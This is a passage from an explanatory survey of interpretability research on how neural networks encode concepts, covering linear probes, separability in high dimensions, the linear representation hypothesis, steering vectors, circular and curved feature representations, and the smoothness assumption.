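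A more flexible probe can still detect a concept when the class means are equal. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the theorem to polynomials. For a quadratic probe to do no better than a constant, the classes must have the same means and the same averages of all squares and pairwise products of coordinates. In the four clusters, the average of the product $h_1h_2$ from the previous section differs between the classes, and a quadratic probe can use this product to identify stripes perfectly. Quirke and Belrose also found that removing the differences between class means from training images slowed learning in every kind of image classifier they tried.

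### Why separation is easy in many dimensions

Linear separability looks like a demanding standard, but it depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a hyperplane can reproduce. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the exact count for hyperplanes through the origin. Allowing a constant $b$ is equivalent to adding one more coordinate that is always 1, so for $m$ points in $d$ dimensions the number of separable labellings is

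$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

out of $2^m$ possible ones. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) uses the same expression as an upper bound for any set of points. It is exact when the points are in *general position*, with no three on a line, no four on a plane and so on.

For the four cluster centres in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3), or 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are the labelling by stripes and its reverse.

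Dividing the formula by $2^m$ gives the probability that a hyperplane can separate randomly labelled points. It equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin. For 400 examples, that means 399 tosses:

| Dimensions | Chance that random labels are separable |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 6 in 10¹¹⁰ |
| 180 | 3% |
| 199 | 50% |
| 220 | 98% |
| 512 | 100% |

For 400 points in general position, the share of two-class labellings that a hyperplane in $d$ dimensions can reproduce equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in 399 fair coin tosses. In 512 dimensions, a hyperplane can reproduce every labelling, because 399 tosses can't produce more than 512 heads. In 5 dimensions, it can reproduce about 170 billion, a negligible share of the roughly $2.6\times10^{120}$ possible labellings. The share changes abruptly when the number of points is about twice the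 number of dimensions.

Separating 400 examples perfectly would be very strong evidence of a pattern in 5 dimensions but no evidence in 512. This is a serious problem for CAVs, which researchers may fit to only 30 images of a concept and 30 random ones. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, being able to separate those 60 points with a hyperplane gives no information about the concept.

Random points whose coordinates come from a continuous distribution satisfy Cover's assumption of general position with probability one, as *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) notes. Real data are often less spread out. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) argues that the assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and adapts the count to this case. The adapted count depends on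 the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, or on the smallest such dimension if different parts of the data need different spaces. If 400 activations in a 512-dimensional layer all lay in one 5-dimensional flat space, the first row of the table would apply. But a thin curve that bends through hundreds of dimensions needs a flat space with hundreds of dimensions to contain it, so points on it can be as easy to separate as points in a shapeless cloud. A researcher therefore can't tell from the size of the layer alone how impressive a separation is.

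### Separable classes and inseparable concepts

Some linear separability is a consequence of how people build classifiers. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider the usual last step, in which the network gives each class $k$ a score $\alpha_k\cdot h+\beta_k$ and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between lions and tigers consists of the points where their scores are equal:

$$(\alpha_{\text{lion}}-\alpha_{\text{tiger}})\cdot h+(\beta_{\text{lion}}-\beta_{\text{tiger}})=0$$

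The boundary that a linear output layer draws between any two classes is a hyperplane. A successful classifier must therefore make its classes linearly separable in the last layer before the output. Alain and Bengio found that classes became steadily more separable with depth in the networks they probed, and they attributed this to that requirement.

Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that nothing similar applies to a concept like stripes, because the network never receives labels for stripes during training. Its classes can therefore be linearly separable when the concept isn't. For example, take the four clusters, let $\alpha_k$ be the centre of animal $k$'s cluster and set every $\beta_k$ to zero. A tiger's activation then scores 2 for "tiger", 0 for "lion", 0 for "cow" and −2 for "zebra". Each of the other animals also scores highest for its own class, so the network classifies every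 photograph correctly, even though no hyperplane separates the striped animals from the rest.

The argument proves that separable classes don't guarantee separable concepts, but not that inseparable concepts are common. Cover's count suggests one reason why they might not be. Stripes aren't linearly separable here because the four clusters lie in a plane. If the layer had a third coordinate that was 1 for zebras and 0 for the other animals, the function $h_1+h_2+4h_3-1$ would be 1 for tigers and zebras and −1 for lions and cows. More generally, if a layer has 2,048 dimensions and the network sorts photographs into 1,000 tight clusters in general position, a hyperplane can separate any group of classes from the rest. Linear separability would be too easy to achieve in such a layer, because it would hold not only for the striped animals but also for the animals whose English names begin with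 a vowel. Real clusters are looser than this, and many concepts vary within a class, so only experiments can settle how common inseparable concepts are.

### What the next layer can compute

The best argument for linear readouts is that they match what a network can do in one step. A typical neuron computes $w\cdot h+b$, the same kind of function as a linear probe, and then applies a ReLU, which keeps the result if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls linearly represented features "linearly accessible" because a neuron in the next layer can select one of them and respond to it consistently. Its authors acknowledge that networks can build and read nonlinear representations with more layers, but suspect that these are generally inefficient.

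For the four clusters, no single neuron in the next layer can respond to all the striped animals and to none of the others. Two neurons can do it between them:

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\text{ReLU}(-h_1-h_2-1)$$

If tigers and zebras are the only striped animals in a dataset, the next layer can detect stripes with two neurons, one that outputs 1 for tigers and 0 for everything else, and one that outputs 1 for zebras and 0 for everything else. Their sum is 1 for striped animals and 0 for unstriped ones, so stripes are linearly separable in that layer even if they weren't in the layer before. A linear readout is therefore a justified test of what one neuron can use immediately, but failing it doesn't show that a concept is missing, because the rest of the network may need only one more layer to extract it.

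Linear separability may not be enough for the next layer to use a concept. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call separability a "weak" linear representation because the gap between the positive and negative examples can be arbitrarily small. They prove that two concepts can each be linearly separable even though no choice of weights in the next layer makes "both are present" linearly separable. Their stricter definition requires a readout that is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of 1 for every positive example and of 0 for every negative one. The concept "cat" in the four clusters meets this standard, since $(h_1+1)/2$ is exactly 1 for cats and 0 for the other animals. When two concepts meet this standard, two neurons in the next layer are enough to make both their "and" and their "or" linearly readable.

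*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats writing a concept linearly and reading it linearly as separate parts of the claim that networks represent concepts linearly. A network might write concepts linearly by building its activation as a sum of one vector for each concept present. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the vectors can't all be perpendicular, so a linear readout for one concept also picks up some of the others.

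Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculates how many dimensions are enough to keep this interference small. For randomly chosen vectors and no other noise, Vompa's bound implies that about 1,160 dimensions are enough for 10,000 concepts with ten present at a time. Linear readouts then recover the strength of every concept to within 0.5, with 99% probability. A guarantee for every possible combination of concepts requires many more dimensions, because the number needed grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts present at once, instead of in proportion to it.

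Nonlinear methods can read concepts from fewer dimensions than linear methods need. For example, one method finds the concept that stands out most, subtracts its contribution and then reads what remains. Vompa notes that transformers can run iterative algorithms of this kind, so a language model could have access to concepts that no linear probe can read from its activations.

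## When is a concept encoded as a direction, a subspace or a curve?

Saying that a concept has a *direction* is a stronger claim than saying that a linear function can read it, because changing only the concept must then move the activation the same way whatever else is in the input. People rely on the stronger claim when they add a fixed vector to a model's activations to make its output more truthful or polite, or when they expect a probe fitted on one kind of text to work on another.

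The four clusters of animals show how much the two claims can differ. Suppose that the animals have only two properties, being a cat and having stripes. Turning a zebra into a tiger changes only the first property and moves the activation from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), a step of (2, 2). Turning a cow into a lion makes the same change to an unstriped animal, but the step is (2, −2), at right angles to the first. So "cat" can be read perfectly from the first coordinate, but it has no single direction. For stripes, the steps point in opposite directions, since adding stripes to a lion is a step of (0, 2) and adding them to a cow is a step of (0, −2).

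If a concept is encoded as a direction, a linear function can read it at least partly. When each positive example is paired with a negative one that differs only in the concept, the difference between the class means is the average of the steps between partners. Steps that all point the same way can't average to zero, so the means differ. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, a linear function then predicts the concept better than a constant does. But it may not separate the classes. For example, if cows are at 0, zebras at 1, lions at 2 and tigers at 3 along a line, adding stripes always adds 1, yet no threshold divides the striped animals from the others.

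### Counterfactual pairs

The idea that networks represent concepts as directions goes by the name of the *linear representation hypothesis*. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers used "linear" in three senses without a clear account of how they were related:

- **Subspace:** the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".
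- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept, such as whether the next word will be English or French.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activation changes the concept, so that a model about to continue "He is the" with "king" produces "queen" instead.

To connect them, they used the last step of a language model. The model has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ it can produce (strictly, every token). It multiplies the final activation $h$ by each of these vectors and turns the results into probabilities:

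$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,h\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\,h\cdot\gamma(y')}}$$

A concept is then defined by counterfactual pairs of output words, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. It has a direction $v$ in the subspace sense if, for every pair,

$$\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})=\alpha v,\qquad \alpha>0$$

The length $\alpha$ can vary from pair to pair, but the direction can't.

The measurement sense follows in one line. When we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the sums in the denominators cancel, so

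$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=h\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)=\alpha\,(h\cdot v)$$

This is a linear probe on $h$ whose weights are $v$, up to scale.

Intervention is harder, because a vector that makes the output feminine shouldn't also change its language. Gender and language are *causally separable*, meaning either can change without affecting the other. Adding a vector $u$ to $h$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $\alpha\,(u\cdot v_{\text{gender}})$ and changes the log-odds of French over English words in proportion to $u\cdot v_{\text{French}}$. So a good steering vector for gender has a positive dot product with $v_{\text{gender}}$ and a zero dot product with $v_{\text{French}}$. The probe's weights $v_{\text{gender}}$ may not meet the second condition.

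### The causal inner product

An invented vocabulary of four words, with vectors in two dimensions, shows the problem:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) |
| queen | (1, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) |
| reine | (2, 1) |

Both feminine words differ from their masculine partners by (1, 0), and both French words differ from their English partners by (1, 1), so each concept has a perfect direction. But adding the gender direction (1, 0) to $h$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "roi" over "king" by 1 each, so it shifts the model's output toward French words as well as feminine ones.

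We can solve this by changing how we measure angles. An inner product multiplies two vectors to give a number, and any suitable matrix $M$ defines one, $\langle v,v'\rangle=v^{\top}Mv'$. Park and colleagues call it a *causal inner product* if it makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular, so that $\langle v_{\text{gender}},v_{\text{French}}\rangle=0$. The vector $u=Mv_{\text{gender}}$ then has a dot product of zero with $v_{\text{French}}$ and a positive dot product with $v_{\text{gender}}$, as a steering vector should. Multiplying by $M$ therefore converts the direction found from word pairs, which also serves as the probe, into the steering vector.

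For $M$, they suggest the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In the four-word vocabulary, that is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad M\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\-4\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding a quarter of this vector, (1, −1), raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves the log-odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The method works exactly in this example because gender and language vary independently across the four words.

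A model's output probabilities give no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product for comparing word vectors. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, we can multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix, and every activation by the inverse of its transpose, without changing any output probability. This can change the angles between word vectors. For reasons like this, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are considered equivalent.

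### What the tests on language models show

Park and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA-2 and found directions for gender, plurals, translation between languages and the relation of a country to its capital. Lee and colleagues note that Park's team found no direction for the relation of a thing to its parts. Park's team also reported that causally separable concepts had nearly perpendicular directions under the causal inner product.

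The right angle between gender and French is weak evidence that they are causally separable. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so nearly all random pairs are within 2 degrees of a right angle. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenged the reported geometry on such grounds, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that the covariance adjustment can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

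By the same arithmetic, differences that point in similar directions are much less likely to arise by chance than nearly perpendicular ones. If the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" had a cosine of 0.3, that would be about 19 times the typical size of the cosine between random vectors. The evidence that a concept has a direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that different concepts have perpendicular directions.

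Lee and colleagues also stress that the theory covers only the last layer. The derivation depends on the model multiplying $h$ directly by the word vectors. In a 32-layer model, another 16 layers of nonlinear computation separate the activation at layer 16 from that multiplication, so the proof does not imply that a direction at layer 16 would work for both reading and steering. Many steering experiments use middle layers, so their conclusions have to rest on their own results rather than on this proof.

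Relying on pairs of single words also restricts the definition. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that no pair of words stands for truthfulness, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different chess pieces. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definition to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

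### Same direction or same vector?

Park's definition lets the steps differ in length, while a stricter one requires them to be identical. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes the two as follows. Let $\phi(z)$ be the activation for an input with properties $z$, and let $z'$ be $z$ with only one concept changed, from value $a$ to value $b$.

- *Directional linearity*: $\phi(z')-\phi(z)=\alpha v$, where $v$ is the same for every pair and $\alpha$ can vary.
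- *Additive linearity*: $\phi(z')-\phi(z)=v$ for every pair.

If adding stripes moved lions by (0, 2) and cows by (0, 1), stripes would be directionally linear but not additively linear, because the direction is the same but the distance differs. Additive linearity lets analogies be solved by adding and subtracting vectors, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Lee and colleagues recount that, with the GloVe word vectors from 2014, this method solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

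The sign of $\alpha$ also matters. Sonthalia and colleagues allow any real number, so under their definition the steps (0, 2) and (0, −2) in the four clusters share a direction. Park requires $\alpha$ to be positive, which rules this out. The score that Sonthalia and colleagues use also rules it out in practice, because opposite steps cancel.

### Fragmented linearity in image models

Changing one concept at a time is easy in text but hard in photographs. For example, no one can find a handwritten 3 that matches a given handwritten 2 in slant, stroke width and everything else. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore had to approximate such matches in their study of 46 *vision encoders*, networks that turn an image into a vector. They covered ten changes of concept, such as 2 to 3, clean to dirty and dog to horse, each across several visually unrelated types of image. For 2 to 3, the types were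 handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots.

Within each type, they paired every image of a 2 with a different image of a 3 so that the total distance between partners in the encoder's space was as small as possible. They assumed that images close together in this space are similar in other respects. Each pair $k$ then gives a difference vector $\Delta_k$. To score *direction consistency*, they compared each difference with the average of all the others:

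$$\mathrm{DC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_k,\hat v_{-k})$$

Here $\hat v_{-k}$ is the average difference with pair $k$ left out. A score of 1 means that all the differences are parallel. To test a direction across types, they took the average difference from one type, such as fingers, and measured its cosine with each difference in another, such as spheres. They counted a score as significant if it was higher than the score for randomly chosen pairs of images, after correcting for the number of tests.

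The average of all the differences is the mean of the 3s minus the mean of the 2s, however the images are paired. Better matching only reduces the scatter of the individual differences around that average. So within one type of image, beating the random baseline requires little more than a clear difference between class means, which is close to the condition for linear decodability. Testing for a shared direction requires comparing the differences across types of image.

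| Change of concept | Significant within a type | Significant across types |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young → old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Ancient → modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 → 3 | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked → raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten concepts | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The percentages here are shares of tests across all 46 models. For the change from 2 to 3, every model had a detectable direction within each of the four types of image. Testing the direction from each type on the other three gives 12 tests per model, or 552 in total, and the direction held in 46.9% of them. For the change from dry to wet, it held in only 18.3%.

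Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern *fragmented linearity*, meaning that a concept has a consistent direction within each type of image, but the directions differ between types. An encoder can in effect learn "three" separately for each type. The researchers suggest that the directions for dogs, horses and ageing are more consistent across types because the images share visual cues. A photograph and a sketch of a horse have the same shape, and faces and hands both wrinkle with age. A handwritten 3 and three raised fingers share no such cue.

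The type of training made a large difference. For the change from 2 to 3, an encoder trained only to classify labelled images failed 8 of the 12 tests across types, while CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, passed all 12. For the change from clean to dirty, the classifier failed 11 of the 12 tests and CLIP failed one.

But a direction can pass with a score near zero. In the classifier, the scores that passed for 2 to 3 were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the directions were almost perpendicular to the changes they were supposed to predict. CLIP's scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across types and from 0.51 to 0.74 within a type. If the types fully shared a direction, it would score about as well across types as within them, so CLIP's directions for "three" are related but far from being a single direction.

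For all ten concepts, models with higher scores within image types also tended to have higher scores across them. Sonthalia and colleagues also used a direction from one type of image to classify images of another, after centring those images with five examples per class. Accuracy was higher in the models with higher scores across types.

### When does training produce a direction?

One line of theory derives directions from the way language models learn. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts $c$, each with a limited number of possible values, generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that a model that predicts the next token perfectly has final activations of approximately this form:

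$$h(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

The bracket lists the log-probability of every possible combination of concept values, given the text. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all texts. If two texts differ in one yes-or-no concept, and each text makes its concepts nearly certain, only the log-probabilities for that concept change. The same part of $A$ multiplies them for every such pair of texts, so the activation moves along the same line.

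The proof requires the model's word vectors to span the space. The approximation also requires that the text and next token together nearly determine the concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts change little between certain choices of next token. These conditions are hard to check for real text, though Liu and colleagues call them mild.

To test this, they used word pairs for 27 concepts from Park and colleagues to compute a direction and train a linear classifier for each concept. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, each classifier's weights lined up with the direction of its own concept and not with the others. The match with its own concept supports the theory, although using the same pairs for both makes agreement easier. The lack of alignment with other concepts would also occur with random vectors in thousands of dimensions.

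Results like this are called *identifiability* theorems because they show how far the data determine what a model represents. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another such theorem, from 2024. Under certain conditions, two models that assign the same probabilities to every text either both have a linear property of this kind or both lack it.

These theorems describe models that have finished learning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also considers the training process, and proves that under its assumptions gradient descent eventually makes a concept's steps parallel. Real networks seldom get that far. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out exactly how the steps align over the course of training in a simplified network without nonlinearities. They call this alignment *abstraction* and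 measure it by a cosine. With two concepts, shape and colour, the abstraction of shape is

$$\alpha=\cos(u_{\text{red}},u_{\text{blue}})$$

where $u_{\text{red}}$ is the step from the average red circle to the average red square, and $u_{\text{blue}}$ is the same step for blue shapes. In the four clusters, the abstraction of "cat" is 0 and that of stripes is −1.

The value depends on two parts of the representation. The *signal* is the part that changes the same way with shape whatever the colour, and the *interaction* is the part whose change reverses with colour. If $\nu$ is the strength of the interaction divided by that of the signal, then

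$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

For "cat", the first coordinate of the four clusters is signal and the second is interaction. They are equally strong, so $\nu=1$ and $\alpha=0$.

Yang and colleagues proved that at the end of training the abstraction in a network with one hidden layer is

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ is the ratio in the raw inputs and $\nu_y$ is the ratio in the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce. If the targets name shape and colour separately, they contain no interaction, so $\nu_y=0$ and the directions become perfectly parallel even if the inputs are a muddle. If $\nu_x=1$ and $\nu_y=1/4$, the abstraction ends at only 1/3. When the targets are more abstract than the inputs, as here, adding layers brings the last hidden layer closer to the targets: with nine hidden layers instead of one, the figure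 rises to 0.55.

A network that starts with very small weights may reach nearly perfect abstraction and stay there for a long time before the abstraction declines towards its final value, so a concept can have a direction at one checkpoint of a model but not at another. With ReLU neurons, even perfectly clean targets don't guarantee parallel directions if the inputs contain more interaction than signal.

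Abstraction matters for probes because it governs how well they transfer. Suppose someone fits a probe for shape on red images and uses it on blue ones, centred on their own midpoint. If the scores for blue images are roughly normally distributed, the probe's error rate is approximately

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a case where half the length of the step is twice the spread. The error rate is 2% if $\alpha=1$, 16% if $\alpha=0.5$, 50% if $\alpha=0$ and 98% if $\alpha=-1$. The last case resembles the early-layer truth probes that got sentences with "not" backwards.

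Yang and colleagues also proved that two common types of nonlinearity never increase a positive abstraction and usually reduce it. They removed the nonlinearity from one block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, just before reading the activations. The steps between translated words became more parallel for all 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of the 18 pairs, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

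### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts, such as the day of the week, can't be encoded as a single direction. Suppose that moving from any day to the next always shifted the activation by a positive multiple of the same nonzero vector $v$. Seven such steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so the shifts would have to add up to zero, which is impossible for positive multiples of $v$.

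A plane has enough room, because the seven days can sit around a circle. But a two-dimensional arrangement might just be two one-dimensional concepts side by side, as latitude and longitude are. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a criterion for telling these cases apart. They call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions:

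- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$.
- The parts are never active together, as with separate vectors for separate breeds of dog.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift achieves this.

The four clusters are reducible. With equal numbers of each animal, the first coordinate gives no information about the second, so the plane splits into two independent features. One feature is "cat" and the other separates tigers and cows from zebras and lions, so neither feature is "stripes".

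If the seven days of the week are instead at the corners of a regular heptagon, with Monday at (1, 0), a first coordinate of 1 determines the second. Any other first coordinate leaves two possibilities for the second. The mutual information between the coordinates is 1.95 bits, and no rotation reduces it.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations, and the *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some line. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest that a feature is irreducible. For the exact heptagon, a narrow band can hold only two of the seven days, so the mixture index is about 29%.

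Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and were unsure whether few exist or their method missed them.

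They then altered the circles while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" At the word "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. So the circle contained nearly all the information the models used about which day the question named.

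Models can represent months on a circle without calculating by rotating around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they took the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Inserting the relevant part from the August question into an addition prompt tended to produce 14. The circle represents the month in the question and later the month in the answer, but they found no circle for the answer at the layer where the model combines the two numbers. One appeared only several layers later.

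Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a plane and a linear probe can find it. But the circles are counterexamples to the claim that every concept is a single direction. Lee and colleagues list other reported shapes, including spirals for numbers and, in an older type of network, concentric layers for a word's position.

### Curves and distances

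Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a definition that covers all these shapes. They treat a concept as a *metric space*, a set of values with a distance between any two. The space might be a line for years, a circle for hues and a tree for biological species. Only the direction of the concept's part of the activation represents its value, because a separate number measures how strongly the concept is present. Their first hypothesis is that values and directions match one to one, and that nearby values have nearby directions.

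If the hypothesis is true, the representation has the same topology as the concept, so a line of values becomes a curve without breaks or crossings, a circle becomes a loop, and seven separate values become seven points. Such a shape is called a *representation manifold*. The simplest case is a concept with a single value, "present", represented by one direction.

The curve may bend through many dimensions even if the concept has only one, and Modell and colleagues suggest that this is useful. Bending the curve lets the next layer compute more functions in one step. For example, suppose the concept is the year, and let $z$ run from 0 for 1900 to 1 for 2000. If the network stores only $z$, a linear probe can pick out late years but not middle ones. If it stores both $z$ and $z^2$, a linear probe can also pick out the 1940s and 1950s, because $z-z^2$ is above 0.24 only when $z$ is between 0.4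 and 0.6.

Their second hypothesis concerns distance. For two values that are close together, the cosine between their directions should depend only on the distance $d$ between the values:

$$\cos=g(d^2),\qquad g'(0)<0$$

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance between their tips is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. When $d$ is small, this is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem that the length of any path along the curve equals the length of the matching path in the concept, multiplied by $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. The curve is therefore a scaled copy of the concept, provided that we measure lengths along the curve and not straight across.

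Modell and colleagues tested this on twentieth-century years in GPT-2 and on colours and dates in an embedding model from OpenAI. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But distances along the curve didn't match the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart. A scale based on the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, gave a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. However, they chose the logarithmic scale after the simpler one had failed, so it needs a test on new data. For dates, ordinary distance around the year gave a correlation of 0.97, while the evidence for colours was weaker.

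A smooth curve through a set of points doesn't show that the network uses the space between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral 7B does use this space for weekdays, since "very early on Monday" was shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

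They also moved the activation up to halfway from one day to the next and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the plane of the circle, along a direction associated with early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but mostly outside that plane.

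Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations between the days on the circle either. When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the activation stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of them and moved inwards. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's later activations changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states than as a continuous ring. Weekdays have only seven values, so the result may not carry over to colours or other concepts that vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues leave those concepts for future work.

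## What does it mean for a concept to be encoded as a smooth region?

Directions and curves describe how an activation moves when a concept changes. A network can also group its activations by a concept without moving them in any consistent way. Each of the four clusters of animals contains only striped or only unstriped ones, but stripes have no single direction, and no line separates the striped animals from the others. Crabbé and van der Schaar think it is fair to say that such a layer encodes stripes well. To define this precisely, they adapted an assumption from semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a mix of labelled and unlabelled examples.

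### The smoothness assumption

Unlabelled examples are often easy to collect, while labelling them takes much more work. A hospital might have a million scans but only enough radiologists' time to label a few thousand. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) illustrates how the unlabelled examples can help, using points that form two crescents with only three labelled points in each. Many boundaries would classify those six points correctly, but the unlabelled points show where the gap between the crescents is, and the boundary probably belongs there.

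This only works if the positions of the points are related to their labels. Knowing how common each input is, $p(x)$, has to help in working out how likely each label is for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$ (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006, *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*). Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, describe an argument that whether it helps depends on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. More data on how common the inputs are can help predict an illness if the inputs are its symptoms, but under the argument's assumptions, it gives no information about who falls ill if they are its causes.

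The *semi-supervised smoothness assumption* is that if two points are close together in a region dense with data, their labels should be close too, or the same if the labels are classes. Ordinary supervised learning relies on a simpler version, in which nearby points should have similar labels regardless of density.

Adding density extends the assumption to distant points connected by a chain of closely spaced points. Each point in the chain should have the same label as the next, so the two ends should match as well, and a single label can spread along a whole crescent. Points on opposite sides of a sparse gap may have the same label or different ones. Ouali and colleagues say that such points must have different labels, but this stronger version would rule out stripes in the four clusters, because tigers and zebras have the same label and a gap between them.

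Chapelle and colleagues relate the smoothness assumption to three others:

- The *cluster assumption* is that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. It is a special case of smoothness if a cluster means a set of points that short paths through dense areas can connect. A class may consist of several clusters.
- *Low-density separation* is the requirement that the boundary between classes should run through areas with few points. This is equivalent to the cluster assumption, since a boundary through a dense area would cut a cluster in two. For example, an image on the boundary between a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1 would look like a very narrow 0, which people rarely write.
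- The *manifold assumption* is that high-dimensional data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. In high dimensions, estimating densities takes an enormous number of examples, and the distances between pairs of points become more alike. If the data lie near such a surface, a learner can measure distances along it and avoid much of this problem.

Mey and Loog point out that researchers use "manifold assumption" in two senses. The version above doesn't involve labels, and they describe a proof for regression that knowing the surface alone gives a learner no advantage in the worst case. The other adds that points close together along the surface have similar labels, which is essentially the smoothness assumption with a different measure of distance.

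### From an assumption to a criterion

In semi-supervised learning, most of the labels are unknown, and the learner guesses them by assuming smoothness. If the assumption is false, the unlabelled data can make the guesses worse. Crabbé and van der Schaar test smoothness instead of assuming it. They already have labels for the concept, and they check whether the arrangement of the activations fits those labels. If it doesn't, the layer doesn't encode the concept in this sense.

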